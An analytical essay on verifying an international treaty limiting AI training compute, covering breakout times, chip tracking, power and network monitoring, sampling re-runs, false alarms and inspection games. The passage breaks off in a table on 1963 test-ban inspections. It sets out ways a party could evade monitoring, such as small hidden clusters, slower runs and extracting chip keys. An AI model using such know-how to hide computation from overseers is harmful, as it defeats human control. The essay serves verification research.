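Iran was to reduce its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and operate only 5,060 of them. It would use only its oldest model and cut its stockpile of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. Fewer and slower machines take longer to enrich a given amount of uranium, and a smaller stockpile leaves more enrichment to do.

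If inspectors needed, say, a month to detect a breach, the old breakout time would leave one or two months to respond and the new one would leave eleven, even if detection were no faster. The White House also listed continuous surveillance of uranium mills and centrifuge production, so the framework aimed to speed up detection.

### How quickly AI chips reach the limits

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, the most their draft allows outside a monitored facility, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. They assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit on an H100. Each chip would then perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 2.5 times the rate of a 16-bit run at 40% of peak speed.

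The table extends the faster rate to larger clusters. The last column shows how long a run 100 times larger than the cap would take, though that size has no legal meaning in the draft.

| Chips | 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 10²⁴ FLOP (cap) | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 116 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days |
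| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

These times are idealised because they assume that doubling the number of chips halves the time. Real clusters lose time to breakdowns and to communication between chips, and a small run may not keep 100,000 chips busy. The times also leave out preparation. But even at a tenth of this speed, 10,000 chips would reach the cap in 12 days.

Periodic inspection is much too slow for clusters of this size. The MIRI draft requires each party to update its register of large clusters at least every 90 days. Between updates, 1,000 chips could complete seven runs at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Monthly visits, the strictest of the nuclear goals, would still leave time for two. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to travel from an international airport to any large cluster within 12 hours, but 100,000 chips could complete four such runs in that time.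 In the nine days OpenAI took to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents, 10,000 chips could complete seven.

Inspectors who arrive late may still detect a breach from missing chips or altered logs, but by then the training run is over and the developer may have copied the weights to other machines. Inspectors who find a copy cannot be sure that it is the only one, so they cannot recover weights as reliably as they could a diverted block of uranium.

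For this reason, Scher and colleagues' draft requires continuous checks of how chips are used in every large cluster, rather than relying on visits. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve any run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it starts. An unapproved run would take almost two years to get from 10²² FLOP to the cap on 16 chips, but less than three hours on 100,000. To stop the larger run in time, monitors would have to be watching before it began and be able to halt it on the spot.

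Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would take almost four months to reach the cap. Clusters of around 1,000 chips may be the most problematic, because other states could overlook them and they would reach the cap in only 12 days.

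### The legal limit and the dangerous level

Passing 10²⁴ FLOP would breach the draft's cap but probably do no harm by itself. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models already trained with more computation than that by mid-2025. The relevant time in the inequality therefore continues past the cap, until training reaches a dangerous level of computation that nobody can identify.

A cluster of 10,000 chips would breach the cap after 28 hours. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cluster would reach that level 116 days into the run. Monitors who noticed the run in its second week would detect the breach many days late, but would still have more than three months to respond. With 100,000 chips, they would have to notice, decide and act within 12 days of the start.

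This also affects how long the parties can spend investigating intent. A run that stopped at 5% over the cap would have used almost none of the margin, whoever caused it, so the parties would have time to find out why it happened. They would not have that time if a run were still going on 100,000 chips, even if the cause were a typing error.

A developer can also start close to the dangerous level by continuing to train a powerful existing model, which is called post-training. The MIRI draft caps post-training of models that predate the treaty at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the main limit. At the rate in the table, 10,000 chips would reach that cap in under three hours. How dangerous the result is depends heavily on the original model, which a count of the new operations does not measure.

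Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their plan leaves too many chips in existence. A country that defied the agreement might be able to use them before others could intervene. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, they estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. The draft also lets its council limit annual chip production so that no party can accumulate enough hardware for a rapid breakout.

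That optimism depends on the response as well as the monitoring. Inspectors inside a data centre may see a forbidden run within minutes, but if the host government expels them and continues the run, other states have to resort to pressure or force. The largest clusters would probably finish the run before sanctions had any effect.

### A pause defined by breakout time

A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before the Trump–Xi summit, would apply the idea behind the Iran deal to AI. It would set the permitted level of development low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from there to a dangerous system. The proposal counts a system as dangerous if it could improve its own successors without human help (recursive self-improvement) or enable attacks with biological weapons. Its author argues against simply freezing development at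 the current frontier or choosing a fixed number of FLOP.

The target includes a margin for error. The author wants the true breakout time to be at least a year, so that slow institutions can react, but admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. A pause designed to provide three years might provide only one, which would be tolerable. If designers aimed for one year and were wrong by the same factor, they would have four months. A response that took three of those months would leave one for detection.

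The author estimates that full recursive self-improvement is only one to two years away at the current pace, so freezing AI at its present level would miss the target. The author therefore favours destroying the weights of at least the most capable models, naming OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Developers would then have to repeat some of their work before going further.

The time this would gain depends on open-weight models, which anyone can download and no government can recall. According to the proposal, the best of them are six to eight months behind the leading closed models. If a violator started from one of the best open models, and repeating the lost work took as long as it did the first time, the breakout time would be between 18 and 32 months. Researchers who had already built the better models would probably repeat the work faster, because they would still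 have their knowledge after the weights were deleted.

The remaining time would have to come from limits on chips. According to the proposal, permitting a stronger model with a given number of chips might leave the same breakout time as permitting a weaker one with twice as many. Negotiators could then choose between giving up models and giving up hardware. The exact trade-off is a guess, but reducing the chips available to any one developer should slow both its experiments and its final training run.

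Treaty members must also consider states that never joined. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China had an agreement but did not enforce it elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to reach the same point. These estimates cover the time needed to catch up with the frontier, but not the further time needed to reach a dangerous level.

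### Why breakout time is hard to hold steady

AI progress can speed up because developers use each model to help build the next. The September proposal predicts that going from 80% to 100% of the way to danger will take less time than going from 60% to 80%. In an invented example with four equal steps to danger, the first step takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All four steps take 22.5 months, but the last two take only 4.5. A treaty that permitted models up to the halfway point would therefore have a breakout time of 4.5 months, though someone judging by the pace of the first step might have expected two years.

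Detection halfway through such a programme would therefore come very late. Uranium enrichment is also uneven, since most of the work goes into reaching the first few per cent. But engineers can calculate how much work remains from the size of the stockpile and the number of centrifuges, while nobody has a comparable formula for AI research.

Better algorithms shorten breakout time even if every party complies. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of a threefold yearly saving in computing power. At that rate, if computing power were the only obstacle, a three-year breakout time would shrink to one year after one year of such progress and to four months after two. A two-year breakout time would shrink to eight months and then to less than three months. A sudden advance as large as the transformer, which gave a 7.2-fold saving, would immediately cut two years to a little over three months.

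These figures probably overstate the effect on any particular programme, because a violator also needs time for research, engineering and data collection, and that time does not shrink at the same rate. But the estimate is based on past progress, and AI systems have since begun to do more of the research, so the current rate could be higher. A treaty that restricted research might slow progress. Even if the threefold saving took two years instead of one, a two-year breakout time would fall to 14 months after one year and eight months after two.

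The same trend shrinks the clusters that monitors must find. Scher and colleagues say the parties would have to divide the permitted size by three each year to keep their assurance constant. A limit of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a single H100 after about two and a half. Soon after that, monitors would have to worry about ordinary consumer computers.

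The parties could respond by lowering the limits as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each council member has a veto. A lower threshold restrains future training but doesn't affect models that developers have already trained lawfully. Under the September proposal, the supervising authority would also consider ordering the destruction of permitted models, for example after someone leaked a more efficient method. A government that had complied with every rule might find such an order hard to accept. If it refused, it would be deliberately breaching the treaty because of a discovery that may have been made in another country.

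The largest problem is measuring how far away a dangerous capability is. The White House could say that Iran was two to three months from enough material for a weapon because physicists know roughly how much a weapon needs, though experts dispute the exact amount. Cochran's organisation has argued that the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. AI researchers have no comparable figure. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ran from 2028 to 2033, or about one to seven years from September 2026. With forecasts that far apart, experts would disagree about whether the same permitted model passed a two-year test.

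Breakout time is more useful for setting limits that inspectors can check than as an obligation in itself, because no inspector could prove that a state had broken a promise to stay two years away from danger. The Iran framework translated a year of warning into limits on the number of centrifuges and the kilograms of uranium. An AI treaty would need to translate its target into limits on chips, FLOP and permitted models, and the parties would have to revise those limits whenever the estimate behind them changed.

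## How monitoring could notice a breach early

A large cluster can pass the MIRI draft's cap within hours, so monitors who wait for signs of training will often be too late. They can gain time by looking for preparations, much as nuclear inspectors can look for a plutonium plant under construction.

Suppose a government bound by the MIRI draft secretly decides to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the cap. It has to obtain chips, find a building with enough power and cooling, assemble a team, train the model, and then use it. The table covers this hypothetical project, and its times are rough judgements based on how each method works.

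| Stage | Visible signs | Who might notice | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Sales, shipments, chips missing from a register | Chip makers, customs officers, the treaty body | Months or years before training |
| Building the site | Construction, power lines, cooling equipment | Satellite analysts, intelligence services, suppliers | Months before training |
| Moving chips | Chips leaving a monitored building | Inspectors, or guards watching cameras | The same day if somebody is watching, otherwise at the next inspection |
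| Training | Power use, network traffic, gaps in the operator's records | Monitors with equipment in the data centre | Minutes to weeks after training starts |
| Using the model | New products, cyberattacks, unexplained scientific or military advances | Rivals, victims, intelligence services | After the breach, and perhaps never |

An employee or a spy could reveal the project at any stage.

Purchases, construction and chip movements are signs of preparation for a breach. They give the most warning but prove little, because a government may also buy chips and build data centres for work the treaty permits. Power readings and network traffic are better evidence because they are signs of the breach itself, but they appear only once it is under way.

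A treaty can treat some preparations as breaches in themselves. The MIRI draft does this by banning clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A hidden cluster above that limit would break the treaty before it trained anything, and inspectors could prove the breach by counting chips, without finding out what the chips were for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that drafters could count refusal to cooperate with a check as a breach.

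### Chips, buildings and people

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024). They propose that owners register every AI chip and its location, and update the register whenever a chip changes hands. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, check a random sample of chips against their identification numbers, and install cameras to check that nobody removes chips. If monitors also followed each new chip from the factory, they could notice a secret purchase when the chip failed to arrive at a declared site.

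Chips might also report their own location. Servers at known places would send a signal to a chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. This gives only a rough position and depends on a secret key inside the chip that proves which chip is answering. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Hashim writes in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* that the proposed US Chip Security Act would require location verification on advanced chips to combat smuggling.

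Satellites can show the construction of a large data centre and its power supply. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and the world has tens of thousands of data centres. Analysts might even mistake a data centre for another kind of industrial building if they didn't recognise its cooling equipment. An operator can also split a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. In 2024 they thought a search might work if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 chips. The MIRI draft later gave a more optimistic figure of around 10,000 H100-equivalents.

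Financial and supplier records could also show signs of a breach. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing companies' finances and collecting information from the firms that supply data centres with specialised equipment. They would also check whether a company's declared activities make sense. For example, monitors should be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to use $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

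A secret project also needs experts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacture, and they suggest checking that these people are not working on covert projects. If several of them left their jobs at once and stopped publishing, other governments would have reason to ask where they had gone, but not yet to accuse anyone.

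### Inside the data centre

Once training starts, an on-site inspector needs special tools to monitor it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, points out that without them, someone in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

Monitoring starts with the operator declaring which chips it used, when and for what, and supplying its code, data and model weights in a form that monitors can test but not copy. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight, so monitors need ways to compare the declaration with what the chips did.

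The simplest measurement is electricity. A meter on each server shows when its chips are active, and monitors can add up the hours. They then estimate how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per hour × share of peak speed achieved)

Suppose the meters show 240,000 chip-hours, which is 1,000 H100 chips running for ten days, and the operator has declared 6.48 × 10²³ FLOP of work. Each chip can perform about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations an hour at peak speed. If the chips ran at half that speed, the declared work would take 180,000 chip-hours, leaving 60,000 unexplained.

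Either a secret run or poor engineering could account for the difference. If the chips had run at 37.5% of peak speed, the declared work would explain all 240,000 hours. Baker and colleagues report that the share of peak speed achieved can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software, so monitors who guess it wrongly could raise a false alarm. One remedy they suggest is to help honest operators reach the efficiency that the monitors assume.

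Monitors could also install network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Chips training one model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, so monitors could check whether the traffic matches the declared work. But tapping all the traffic would require redesigning some of the hardware next to the chips.

Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting traffic between groups of chips. Engineers would divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A pod could still answer users' questions in text, but the pods could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the arrangement with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. However, the limits would hamper lawful services that handle images or video, and new training methods might make the limits ineffective.

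The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. A chip could sign a record of the code and data behind each result, and protected start-up software could prevent the operator from omitting records. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

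Auditors working inside a laboratory might learn of a run before it starts, from a budget request or a planning meeting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Early detection needs something close to continuous verification, since annual audits leave the same gaps as periodic inspections.

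### Checking a random sample

Monitors can also test a declaration by repeating part of the training. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's weights. Monitors would choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, train from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether they reached the later one. They would do this in a separate cluster that both sides had secured, so that the developer's secrets did not leak. The results may not match exactly, because hardware introduces random differences. In some experiments, those differences were small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

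Suppose 1% of the workload segments in a data centre break the rules, and monitors check ten random segments a day. Each check has a 99% chance of missing the bad segments, so the chance that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The monitors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad segment within 30 days. On average, they would find the first one after 100 checks, or ten days.

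This calculation assumes that every chip is declared, every check gives the right answer, and the operator cannot predict which segments the monitors will choose. If the monitors recognised only half of the bad segments they checked, they would need about 600 checks for the same confidence.

The number of checks needed to find a breach depends on the share of segments that break the rules, so a run of a given size is easier to hide in a larger data centre. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 1% of the work equals 1,000 chips running full time, which could reach the MIRI cap in 12 days. Ten checks a day would have about a 70% chance of finding a bad segment by then, and 25 a day about 95%. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, the same run would take up 10% of the work, and 29 checks in total would give a 95% chance of finding a bad segment.

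Random checks work poorly if very few segments of a declaration are false, so Baker and colleagues recommend adding less demanding tests that monitors can apply to every segment. Monitors also cannot re-run work that the operator did not declare, so they would have to discover it another way, such as by finding unexplained chip-hours.

### How six layers could work together

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research institute RAND, divide the monitors' task into four questions. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four. The table shows the three layers that use hardware.

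| Question | Features built into chips | Network taps | Power and other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the declared work happen as described? | Signed records | Compare traffic with the declaration | Re-run random segments |
| Did the declared work obey the rules? | Test the model on the operator's protected chips | Test it on separate, trusted chips | Test it on separate, trusted chips |
| Did declared chips do anything else? | Signed records that the operator cannot omit | Look for unexplained traffic | Look for unexplained chip-hours |
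| Are there undeclared chips? | Chips that refuse forbidden work | Servers that refuse forbidden work | Track chips from factory to disposal |

The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each could provide evidence on any of the questions.

A government that wants to cheat will do so where monitors are least likely to catch it, so the system's effectiveness depends on its weakest check. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden clusters. A careful government would build a hidden cluster and face a 20% chance of being caught, however much monitors improved their checks on declarations. Adding an independent method with a 50% chance of finding hidden clusters would raise the chance of detection to 60%. The gain would be smaller if the same deception could defeat both methods.

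Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. The layers that rely on people can also protect the technical ones, because a government needs specialists to tamper with chips or falsify records, and any of those specialists might reveal it.

Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. GPT-4's developers listed 287 contributors, Llama 3's listed 529 and Gemini's listed 1,254. These lists probably omit many people who built or maintained the data centres. Still, a government could run a secret programme with a smaller, loyal team and tell each member as little as possible.

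To make whistleblowing safer, Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the monitors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. Visitors would also review the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, and might notice a wrong figure even if they knew nothing of a breach. Monitors could set up such a programme quickly, but a useful report might come at any time, from before the first chip arrived to years after the model was finished.

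National intelligence services can look for breaches without the suspected government's cooperation, and Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that one state acting alone can see only the broad outline of another's activities, such as its investments in chips and power, and cannot reliably find out what the chips are computing.

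The six-layer scheme covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. In 90 days, 3,000 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 23 times the MIRI cap. A run just above the cap could use too little power to distinguish from the sensors' measurement error, or involve a team too small to include a whistleblower. The MIRI draft would therefore need finer monitoring than most of these layers could provide.

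### What works now

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to develop.

| Method | Estimated development time |
|---|---|
| Chip register, counting chips on site, satellite images, tracking experts | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre | Under 2 years |
| A secure processor fitted beside existing chips | 1–2 years, plus about a year for production and installation |
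| Locating chips with timed signals | 2–4 years |
| Seals and other means of revealing tampering with chips | 1–5 years |
| Strong security built into new AI chips | 3–5 years |

Two years have passed since then, but a working device is closer only if somebody has funded and done the work. In early 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no attention. They identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure devices, and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. Interest has grown since. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that a workshop in May 2026 drew over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss topics such as sensors and re-running workloads.

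Two of the main studies seem to disagree about how soon states could verify a treaty. Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all parties trust.

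The difference comes largely from how much access each study expects governments to grant. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and argue that inspectors with enough physical access could often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume harder conditions, in which the treaty must still cover chips that militaries and intelligence agencies use for secret work. A treaty could therefore start sooner if governments accepted intrusive inspections, but otherwise might have to wait for better devices.

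Baker and colleagues similarly think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint US–Chinese paper from November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues sort the methods into three groups, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and work with governments and industry.

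The agreement among the three earlier studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share authors. Miles Brundage worked on both the RAND and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher worked on both the MIRI and Oxford ones. The studies' timetables are also expert judgements, and nobody has yet tried the full set of methods against a state determined to hide something.

Researchers have tested some parts of this monitoring. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps data confidential while processing it. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the enclave kept the model's weights and AVERI's test questions confidential. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted weights and questions entered the enclave. An article in Lawfare,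 an American publication on law and security, argues that a similar method, which OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic had piloted, was ready for use at scale.

These tests show that an outsider can examine a willing company's model without taking a copy, but not that the company has declared all its models. Google also supplied the enclave, so a rival government would need some other reason to trust that hardware. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers the underlying technology ready for low-sensitivity work on a limited scale, but says extremely sensitive work will require serious investment in data-centre security.

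If a treaty took effect now, its monitors could count declared chips, watch facility gates, study satellite images and talk to employees. They could also confirm that a cluster was switched off by checking that it drew no power. Proving what a running cluster was computing would be much harder, so for now monitors would be better able to notice preparations for a breach than the breach itself.

### Chips that nobody declared

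Checks on declared data centres cannot detect a run that uses unregistered chips. One MIRI author has guessed that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape registration. The number is very uncertain, since the high end of that range is 50 times the low end. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024. The low end is less than 1% of those shipments, and the high end is a quarter to a third.

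These chips would probably have many owners, including small companies and universities with no interest in breaking the treaty. But a secret programme would not need all of them, since a cluster of 10,000 could exceed the MIRI cap in little more than a day. Monitors could re-run all the declared work in the country and still find nothing wrong.

New chips are easier to track than old ones are to find. Monitors can watch a small number of factories, but millions of chips have already left them without any central record of where they went. Because few companies make AI chips, their sales records could help locate many of these chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find because they have no distinctive physical properties and look like other computers from a distance. To find those chips, monitors would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence services.

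Manufacturers could design future chips to block forbidden work, or to stop working properly unless an authority regularly renewed their licence. An undeclared cluster of these chips would be of little use to a secret programme unless it defeated the locks. Whoever controlled the licences could abuse that power, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The locks would not cover existing chips unless somebody found them and fitted them with extra hardware.

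The problem would probably be worst in a treaty's first years. Honest owners would also be most likely to miss the deadline for declaring their clusters during that period, so an undeclared cluster would not by itself prove that anyone had hidden it.

### Monitoring research and use

The MIRI draft also bans some kinds of research, which leaves fewer traces than a large training run. A new algorithm may fit in a small file or in somebody's memory. Baker and colleagues chose to monitor computation partly because chips take up more space than stored data or algorithms. Research usually needs experiments, but many are too small to reach the monitoring thresholds. Monitors would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors, and might hear of a discovery only after other laboratories had started using it.

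Automating AI research makes a breach harder to notice early. As AI agents do more of the research, fewer people know what a project is working on, so fewer can report it. The agents may also run on the same chips that serve customers, where their activity would not look like a large training run. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still be involved, such as managers and data centre maintenance staff, but the maintenance staff might not know what the agents were studying.

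In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures.

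Limits on how people use AI raise a different problem, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. To establish that nobody is using a model for a forbidden purpose, monitors need to know where every copy is running. Scher and Thiergart think a promising approach is to keep the weights inside a secure data centre and watch that centre closely. This cannot work once the weights are public or stolen.

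Monitors can test a public product from outside, but not a model that a government uses only within its own agencies. They might have to infer that model's use from an unusual military or scientific advance, which could also have an innocent explanation. Mobile devices are even harder to monitor. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and expect them to still be limited after five years of serious work.

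Developers could also train AI models to refuse to help anyone violate a treaty. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the models of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that models could also report violations. A government could have engineers remove this behaviour, but the engineers would then know about the violation and could report it themselves.

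## False alarms and missed breaches

Every monitoring method can raise false alarms and miss real breaches. If monitors make a method more sensitive, they will miss fewer breaches but suspect more honest operators. They can reduce both errors by collecting more evidence, but that takes time, and a large training run may be finished in days.

Monitors could compare the chip-hours a data centre uses with the work its operator declares. Even at an honest site, the unexplained amount varies with the software's efficiency. Suppose it typically swings by 24,000 chip-hours a day, and a secret run on 1,000 chips adds another 24,000 a day. After one day, the run is hard to distinguish from an ordinary swing. After 16 days, the run has added 16 times its daily amount, while the random swings have partly cancelled out and total only about four times their daily size (the square root of 16). The table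 uses these illustrative numbers to show how often monitors would wrongly flag an honest site if they set the alarm to catch 90% of such runs.

| Days of evidence | Honest sites wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 12 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.07% |

A training run on 1,000 chips can reach the MIRI draft's cap in 12 days. Monitors who decided after four days would have eight left to respond, but they would flag about a quarter of the honest sites. If they waited for 20 days of evidence, they would rarely be wrong, but the run would have passed the cap eight days earlier.

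### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate alarm is usually wrong if breaches are rare. If 500 monitored sites each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day, they would produce about 180 false alarms a year (500 × 0.001 × 365). If a real breach occurred once every two years and monitors always caught it, there would be one real alarm for about every 365 false ones.

In this example, an alarm has less than a 0.3% chance of being real, even though the false alarm rate is only 0.1%. That rate is how often an honest site triggers the alarm, and hundreds of honest sites could trigger it every day of the year. An official who hears the rate might wrongly conclude that an alarm is 99.9% certain to be real.

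Further checks can help a great deal. Suppose that after each alarm, experts spend three days re-running part of the declared work. They confirm 90% of real alarms and wrongly confirm 1% of false ones. If they confirm an alarm, inspectors then spend a week visiting the site, with the same error rates. The table covers two years and assumes that each check makes its errors independently.

| Stage | Time since alarm | False alarms left | Chance of still having the real breach | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
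|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alarm | 0 days | 365 | 100% | 0.3% |
| After re-running work | 3 days | 3.7 | 90% | 20% |
| After site visit | 10 days | 0.04 | 81% | 96% |

If neither check dismisses an alarm, the parties can be fairly sure it is real, but the two checks together take ten days and have a 19% chance of dismissing a real breach. A developer with 10,000 chips could complete two runs at the cap in the first three days. The checks also need staff. At three days each, 180 alarms would keep one team busy all year and a second team busy for about half of it.

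These gains depend on the checks being independent. If an unusual but lawful program triggers a false alarm on the meters and also misleads the experts who re-run the work, they will confirm the false alarm. If 10% of the false alarms had a cause like this, the experts would wrongly confirm about 40 over two years, instead of fewer than four, and only one confirmed alarm in 45 would be real.

### Adding up weak evidence

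In a sequential test, monitors reassess the evidence after every reading and stop as soon as it is strong enough in either direction, so they do not have to choose the length of the test in advance.

For each reading, monitors calculate how many times as likely it would be during a breach as at an honest site, then multiply these ratios together. A reading that is three times as likely during a breach triples the total, and one that is half as likely halves it. If monitors accept a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest site and a 10% chance of missing a breach, they raise an alarm when the total passes about 900 (0.9 ÷ 0.001) and clear the site when it falls below about 0.1 (0.1 ÷ 0.999).

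In the example with 1,000 chips, a fixed-length test would need 20 days to reach those error rates. A sequential test would detect the run in about 12–14 days on average and clear an honest site in five or six. Monitors would then start a new test. Across 500 sites, they could expect no more than about 40 false alarms a year, compared with 180 from the daily alarm.

A government can get more computation past this method by using fewer chips for longer. If it halves the number of chips, the signal is half as strong and a fixed-length test must run four times as long to detect it, so the secret run completes twice as much computation before anyone notices. A run on 10,000 chips would stand out in a single day's readings, but by then it would be only four hours from reaching the cap.

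Keeping a long series of readings also exposes more than a single reading does. According to the article in War on the Rocks, even a sequence of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the data and learn more from it later with better AI.

### When the inspected party chooses the moment

The calculations so far treat breaches as random events, which suits accidents better than deliberate breaches. Deliberate breaches can be modelled mathematically as an inspection game, in which the inspected party knows how the inspector works and chooses whether and when to cheat. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) writes that the inspector aims to deter illegal activity and, if it happens anyway, to detect it with the highest probability and as soon as possible.

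*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) counts a breach as deterred if the inspected party expects to gain less from it than from complying. Say a government gains 1 from an undetected breach and loses 4 if the others catch and punish it. With a 30% chance of being caught, it expects to gain 0.7 and lose 1.2, a net loss of 0.5, so it complies. But punishment after false alarms can lead the same government to cheat. If there is a 15% chance that the others will punish it even when it complies, its expected loss from complying is 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 it expects to lose by cheating.

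The timing of inspections also matters. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) treats inspection as a sequential game. In a simple version that shows why the order of moves matters, inspectors visit once during the year and once at the end, and never miss a breach. A fixed first visit at the end of June would leave the six-month gap described earlier.

The inspectors could instead choose the first date at random and keep it secret. If the government must fix its own starting date in January, the best random schedule limits the expected detection time to 12/e months, or about 4.4, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. If the government can wait for the inspectors to leave before it starts, surprise no longer improves the average, and the inspectors cannot guarantee one below six months. An early visit leaves the government most of the year to cheat, and a late visit gives just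 as much time to a government that started in January.

Random visits still remove the periods in which a government can be sure that nobody will come. If inspectors are equally likely to arrive on any day and visit once every six months on average, they have about a 6% chance of arriving during a 12-day run. In the example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, a government is deterred only if its chance of being caught is above 20%, which would require a visit about every 54 days on average. Inspectors can publish these odds without reducing their chance of catching a breach, and a government that believes they will keep to the odds has more reason to comply.

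### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, nuclear test ban negotiators disagreed over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year, and so over how many doubtful alarms each side could investigate. They expected far more unexplained tremors than inspections.

The US State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) contains CIA director John McCone's notes of a February meeting with William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified and suspicious events in the Soviet Union each year. He thought intelligence could explain perhaps half of them, leaving 20–25. Official US policy still called for ten inspections, but Foster thought six would be acceptable.

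The table estimates the effect the disputed numbers would have had. It assumes that there are 25 unexplained earthquakes a year in addition to the hidden tests, and that inspectors choose events at random and always recognise a test.

| Hidden tests in a year | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
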